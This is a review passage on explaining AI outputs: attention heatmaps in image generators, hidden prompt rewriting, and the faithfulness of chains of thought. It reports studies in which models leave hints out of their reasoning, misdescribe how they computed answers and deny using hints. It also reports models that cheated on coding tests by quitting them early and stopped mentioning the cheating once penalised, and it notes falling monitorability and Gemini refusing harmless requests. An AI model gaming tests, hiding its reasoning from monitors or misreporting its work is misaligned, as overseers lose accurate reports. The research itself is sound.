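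A more direct test is to change or delete a word in the prompt and regenerate the picture from the same starting noise. But a small edit can rearrange the whole picture, which is one reason Tang and colleagues used attention instead.

To prevent this, they used a technique from Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that keeps the original picture's attention maps while the text changes. They started with "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", for which the "rusty" map covered much of the background. When they replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden", the shed turned grey or wooden as well. The heatmap matches the result of the counterfactual test here, although the team shows only a few such examples. Keeping the maps fixed also stops the new word from changing the layout, so the test misses that part of the word's effect.

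In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared attention with word changes on a larger scale. They collected 698 prompts that mention something without asking for it to appear as a real object in the scene, such as "His vest is as green as a cucumber". The eight image generators they tested wrongly drew the object in 41% to 73% of the pictures. When they replaced the object's name with a blank, it appeared in at most 9% of the pictures for any generator and type of prompt, so the word clearly caused most of these mistakes.

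The team then rewrote each prompt so that the object belonged in the picture, as in "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber", and used the same starting noise. In three open models, the object's name received 83% to 90% as much attention in the original prompt as in the rewritten one. A heatmap can therefore show where the cucumber is, but it barely shows whether the cucumber belongs in the picture. Words such as "no" and "like", which should have kept the object out, received less attention than ordinary words.

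A word that gets little attention can still affect the picture through another word's vector. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded whole prompts, replaced the vectors of all but a few tokens with padding, and generated pictures from what was left. The vector for "pool" alone produced a pool table when the prompt was "a pool by a table", and a swimming pool when it was "a pool by a chair". A heatmap for "pool" would highlight the pool table without showing that the word "table" had changed what "pool" meant.

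Kaplan and colleagues found that a word or phrase had picked up visual information from another in about 11% of the 15,950 pairs they tested. The estimate is rough because the AI model that judged the pictures was right in only 81% of the cases that people checked. They also found that many tokens hardly affect the picture. In "pelican", which the encoder splits into "pe", "lic" and "an", only "lic" produced the bird. When a picture matched its prompt, it still matched about 98% of the time after all such redundant tokens were removed.

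Other researchers have changed the attention instead of the words. Seg4Diff blurred the attention from image regions to text in individual layers of Stable Diffusion 3. In the layers that matched words to regions best, this produced pictures that no longer fitted the prompt, so attention there seems to matter. However, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) blocked only the token that received the most attention in each head, keeping the prompt and noise fixed. Across 553 prompts for the same model, the pictures changed but matched the text about as well as before.

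These results are compatible, because Seg4Diff disturbed a layer's attention to the whole prompt, while Wu and Summa blocked one token per head. Wu and Summa's result is good evidence against using the amount of attention to measure importance. But they didn't identify which tokens they blocked, and some may have been padding, so their result doesn't show that attention to "dog" is irrelevant to drawing a dog.

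Timing is another problem for maps that add up all the steps. *D-Fusion* (2025) reports that attention maps are vague in the early steps and locate objects precisely only in the middle ones. But a word may already have had much of its effect by then. In an example from *DifFRACT* (2026), suppressing signals related to "watercolor" in the first two of Flux's four steps removed the watercolour style from a picture of a cat. Doing the same in the last two steps left the picture visually identical. The sharpest part of a heatmap may therefore show where the model has already placed an object, rather than how the word led the model to place it there.

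### When the model receives a different prompt

All of these tests require knowing what text the image model received, which differs from the user's wording if a service rewrites requests. Huang and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 paper on DALL-E 3 as an early description of this practice. They report that current commercial systems also do it, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, Google's Nano Banana and Ideogram v3. Ideogram returns the rewritten prompt, but OpenAI and Google don't. People who run an open model themselves can send it their exact words or read the output of a rewriter such as Qwen's.

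The best-known case of an image service departing from users' requests is Google's Gemini. In February 2024 it produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, and Google stopped it from generating people. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The feature had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. It's unclear whether prompt rewriting was involved, because Raghavan doesn't say whether "tuning" meant training the model, adding words to prompts or both.

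Hidden additions to a request can mislead a user about why a picture looks the way it does. Suppose a service secretly adds "of varied ethnicity" to every request that mentions a person. A user asks for "a Viking on a beach" and gets a Black Viking. Since "Viking" is the only word in the request that describes the man, the user might conclude that the image model learned from its training pictures to associate Vikings with Black men. Deleting "Viking" would seem to confirm this, because the request would no longer mention a person, so the service would add nothing and the picture would show an empty beach. The word did affect the picture, but partly by causing the service to add the hidden phrase.

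Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI*, had already proposed that a model should explain to users how it corrects for bias, or let them control the correction. Showing users the rewritten prompt would be a simple way to do part of this.

Huang and colleagues measured how much rewriting a prompt can affect the picture. Some of their prompts exclude an object, such as one asking for a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene". Qwen-Image drew the unwanted object in 64% of pictures when it received the original text, 81% with Qwen's own rewriter, and 8% with Ideogram's. Qwen's rewriter nearly always stated that the object was absent, while Ideogram's nearly always didn't mention it. Someone who saw only the request and a horse-free bathroom might think the image model had understood "no", when it had probably never received the word "horse".

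The same uncertainty affects Huang and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-Image can leave an object out when told to. They took prompts about thoughts and memories and added a sentence saying that the imagined object should not appear in the image. The object then appeared in 14% of GPT-Image-1.5's pictures, down from 89%, while the rate barely changed in five open models. The conclusion is true of the service as a whole, but OpenAI doesn't return the rewritten prompt, so we can't tell whether the image model followed the instruction or the rewriter deleted the object's name.

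## Asking the model to explain its own answer

An outsider can't search GPT-Image's training data or read its rewritten prompts, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. This takes one more sentence in the prompt and no access to the model's weights. The reply is in ordinary language, so it is easy to understand, but it is hard to find out whether it is faithful.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses two prompt templates. One instructs the model to think step by step and put its answer at the end, and the other instructs it to answer first and then explain briefly. Researchers call the text a model writes before its answer a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones.

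Most language models write one token at a time, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have influenced it. A chain of thought can influence the answer because it comes first and the model receives it as input, but the answer doesn't necessarily depend on it.

### Reasons that come too late

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case of a model giving a misleading explanation after its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal signals of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and didn't mention the lookup.

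Even when a model writes a chain of thought before its answer, the answer can already be largely settled. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a probe to find a model's answer in its internal signals before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the signals along the probe's direction changed the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, so the signals seem to have helped determine the answer.

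### A pattern in the example answers

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that chains of thought can leave out a decisive influence on the model's answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always had the same letter, then asked a new question. The models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the chains of thought contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

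Later experiments put a hint into the question itself. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and a piece of grading code. One hint began "You have gained unauthorized access to the system" and then gave an answer.

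To find out whether a model used a hint, researchers ask the same question with and without it. A case counts if the model chooses a different option without the hint and the hinted option with it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes the measure as a fraction, which in words is:

disclosure rate = switches to the hinted answer that credit the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

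If a hint changes 120 answers and the model's reasoning includes the hint as a reason for 30 of them, the rate is 25%. Chen's team reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

### One question with and without a hint

Take the question "Which planet has the shortest day: Earth, Mars, Jupiter or Saturn?" An invented model might respond like this:

| Prompt | Reasoning | Answer |
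|---|---|---|
| Question only | Gas giants spin faster than rocky planets. Jupiter turns once in just under 10 hours, and Saturn takes a little longer. | Jupiter |
| Question and "An astronomy professor believes the answer is Saturn" | Gas giants spin faster than rocky planets. Saturn turns once in less than 11 hours. | Saturn |

Every sentence in the second chain of thought is true, but the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the professor, the one thing that changed the answer. A reader would conclude that the model chose Saturn because of the planet's speed and would expect the same answer without the professor, which the first row shows is wrong. A developer trying to fix the mistake might give the model more astronomy to read, when the problem is that it defers to professors.

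This assumes that the hint caused the switch. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, and if those changes were spread evenly over the three other options, a third of them would land on the hinted one. In those cases, leaving the hint out of the explanation isn't misleading.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the subtler objection that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one example, a model first answers that nobody could transport a coin along a sea of mercury, because the coin would probably sink. After a hint from a professor, it answers yes. Most coins do float on mercury, so the hint may have prompted the model to reconsider density, and the new reasoning may then have produced the new answer. The text would then be a cause of the answer but an incomplete account of it. This is a fair criticism of treating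 the disclosure rate as a complete measure of faithfulness. But the text still doesn't tell the reader why the model changed its answer, because it leaves out the professor's hint.

Researchers can also test reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Rates reached 13% for one production model, but were only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. This kind of failure is therefore rare in reasoning models, even in the two that often failed to mention hints.

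### Measurements from 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. Across the five kinds of hint that add text, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning credited the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, since the rate was 81.0% for Ai2's Olmo-3.1-32B-Think but 56.3% for QwQ-32B, which has about as many parameters.

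DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more as disclosure, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. The higher rate therefore doesn't establish that models have become much more open since 2025.

The method of judging also matters a lot. Young's other method counted any matching keyword as disclosure, for example a reference to what the professor believed. Three AI judges assessed the remaining cases.

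| Hint | Credited, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Credited, according to keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half of their chains of thought showed that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A chain of thought can thus mention an influence and still understate it.

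All of these hints were wrong, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, explanations are least complete when the influence was helpful. That may be harmless in a puzzle, but it is a problem for a teacher who wants to know whether a model solved a problem or found the answer key.

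Many users never see the full chain of thought, because several companies show only a summary or the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select one answer, and a short reply has no obvious place for a comment on the hint. Some models have also denied that a question contained any hint while using it, according to earlier findings described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026).

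Reading the text isn't always the best way to detect a hint's effect either. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes, used before the model had written any reasoning, predicted its use of a hint as well as an AI monitor that read the whole chain of thought.

The newest commercial models seem to be getting harder to monitor through their reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning reveals its behaviour to a monitor. OpenAI says the evidence comes largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. It still concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

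### Tasks that a model can't do silently

To use a professor's opinion, the model only has to copy a letter, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, thinks of the chain of thought as a scratchpad more than a report. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that chains of thought should be much more informative when the model needs them to do the task.

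To test this, METR replaced multiple choice with mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. It kept problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, then added to each problem one of 131 clues to its answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. For each clue, METR measured the probability the model gave to the right answer when it wrote no reasoning. METR counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if this probability was 1% or less.

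METR examined 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B with clues of this harder kind. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is strong evidence for METR's main claim, but the standard is looser than in the hint experiments. A model passes if it writes out the main steps from clue to answer, even if it gives a false account of where they came from. In one of METR's illustrations, the model attributes the numbers to a dream and still passes. The stricter standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, and models did not do this reliably even with hard clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

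METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the model's output, without the clue, and asked whether the model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without one. Even for the easiest clues, which models often didn't mention, it detected about 99% of the runs. A reader can therefore often tell that something is wrong with a chain of thought even when it doesn't mention a clue, perhaps because it shows too little work to reach the answer.

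Even at these rates, most of the detector's alarms could be false if clue use is rare. If it occurs in 100 of 10,000 runs, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so roughly four in five alarms would be false.

### Explanations in the training data

Schneider suggests that the quantity and quality of explanations in the training data affect how a model explains itself. For example, if the data paired correct answers with faulty explanations, a model could do well on tasks and still explain its answers badly. Schneider adds that this effect has received less attention than the effect of data quality on performance.

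Training on better human explanations could plausibly make a model's explanations of its answers clearer and more correct, but is less likely to make them faithful to how the model produced those answers. A textbook explains how a pupil should add 36 and 59, and a model that has read many textbooks will give the same explanation. But almost nothing in ordinary training text describes how that particular model adds, so better human explanations might make its account of itself more convincing without making it more accurate.

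Developers could write training examples instead, but they have no faithful explanations to copy. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this and trains models on "pseudo-faithful" explanations, which are more likely to pass tests of faithfulness than the model's original ones. Good examples also differ between models, because a word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's.

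### Rewarding a model for naming the cause

Counterfactual tests can replace the missing examples. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) started with questions such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. They inserted a word, such as "secretly", and checked whether the model's answer changed, perhaps from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model then had to explain its answer. It received a reward of 1 for mentioning the word if the insertion had changed the answer, or for leaving the word out if it hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the word would earn no more than one that never did.

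Reinforcement learning raised the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation from around zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relation. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, the explanations would be right about the word in 77% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

Cheah and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train other copies to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. These models became fairly good at it, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552. But they often still wrote in their explanations that the word had made no difference, so learning to detect an influence evidently doesn't teach a model to mention it.

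Results for inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the answer, are harder to interpret. The paper reports the same scores for detection after fine-tuning as for disclosure after reinforcement learning, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. Two different tests are unlikely to match to three decimal places in both models, so one pair may be a copying error.

The reward also relied on decisions the model had made before training. Cheah and colleagues point out that some of the improvement could come from the model's later decisions drifting towards those earlier ones. Training also transferred weakly between kinds of influence, so a model that learns to report one kind may not report another. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.178 on opinions, and Qwen didn't show the same effect.

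*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to more general statements. It asks a model how it handles requests that involve discrimination, separately gives it such a request, and checks whether the description predicts the response. The model could become more consistent by describing its behaviour more accurately or by changing its behaviour to fit the description. Either would make the description more reliable, but only the first would explain what the model did before training.

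*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its own internal signals better than a method built from another model can. This comparison is useful because if an outside model did just as well, we would have little reason to think that a self-explanation draws on any special access to the computation behind the answer.

### When good-looking reasoning earns the reward

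Other rewards can make explanations worse. Cheah and colleagues criticise an earlier method, MARIO, for rewarding explanations that lead an outside judge to the correct answer. An explanation like "I chose B because the professor did" would help the judge less than a tidy argument for B, so training could teach the model to hide its biases.

Penalising a model for its reasoning carries a similar risk. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on models that cheated at programming tasks, for instance by quitting the tests early so that the program seemed to pass. A monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one also given its reasoning caught 95%. When OpenAI penalised another model for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less but didn't stop, and mentions of cheating disappeared from its reasoning.

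This isn't surprising, because a model in reinforcement learning can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it, and the training makes both more likely. The reasoning therefore becomes less informative as a developer trains it to look better. Rewarding correct answers doesn't solve the problem either. Young reports that when Chen's team trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

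### Checking an answer and learning its cause

People ask for explanations partly to check whether an answer is right. Schneider notes that an unfaithful explanation may be good enough for this. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. A reader can check both steps whether the model followed them or remembered the result. The account of carrying digits also lets a reader confirm that 36 and 59 make 95, although it leaves out part of how Claude did the sum.

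However, an error in the explanation doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in one step and later use the right value without mentioning the correction, so the third side might be 16 cm in one line and 13 cm in the next. Explanations may also be least helpful on hard questions, where people need them most. Schneider cites a study in which GPT-3's explanations got much worse as the examples got harder, while people's explanations declined less.

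Checking a model's steps is not enough to learn why it gave an answer. Someone who looked up the length of a day on each planet would discover that Saturn was wrong, but not whether the professor's opinion had influenced the model. To find that out, they would have to remove the opinion from the prompt and ask again. A self-explanation can suggest what to remove, and it is most useful when it names something specific, such as a phrase in the question.

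Researchers often skip that test. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and 21.7% relied on them as accounts of the model's actual reasoning. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%. These figures are a language model's estimates, and the medical sample is small. Still, while a doctor can check a recommended dose against a reference book, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a drug company's name in the prompt gives no hint that the name affected the choice of drug.
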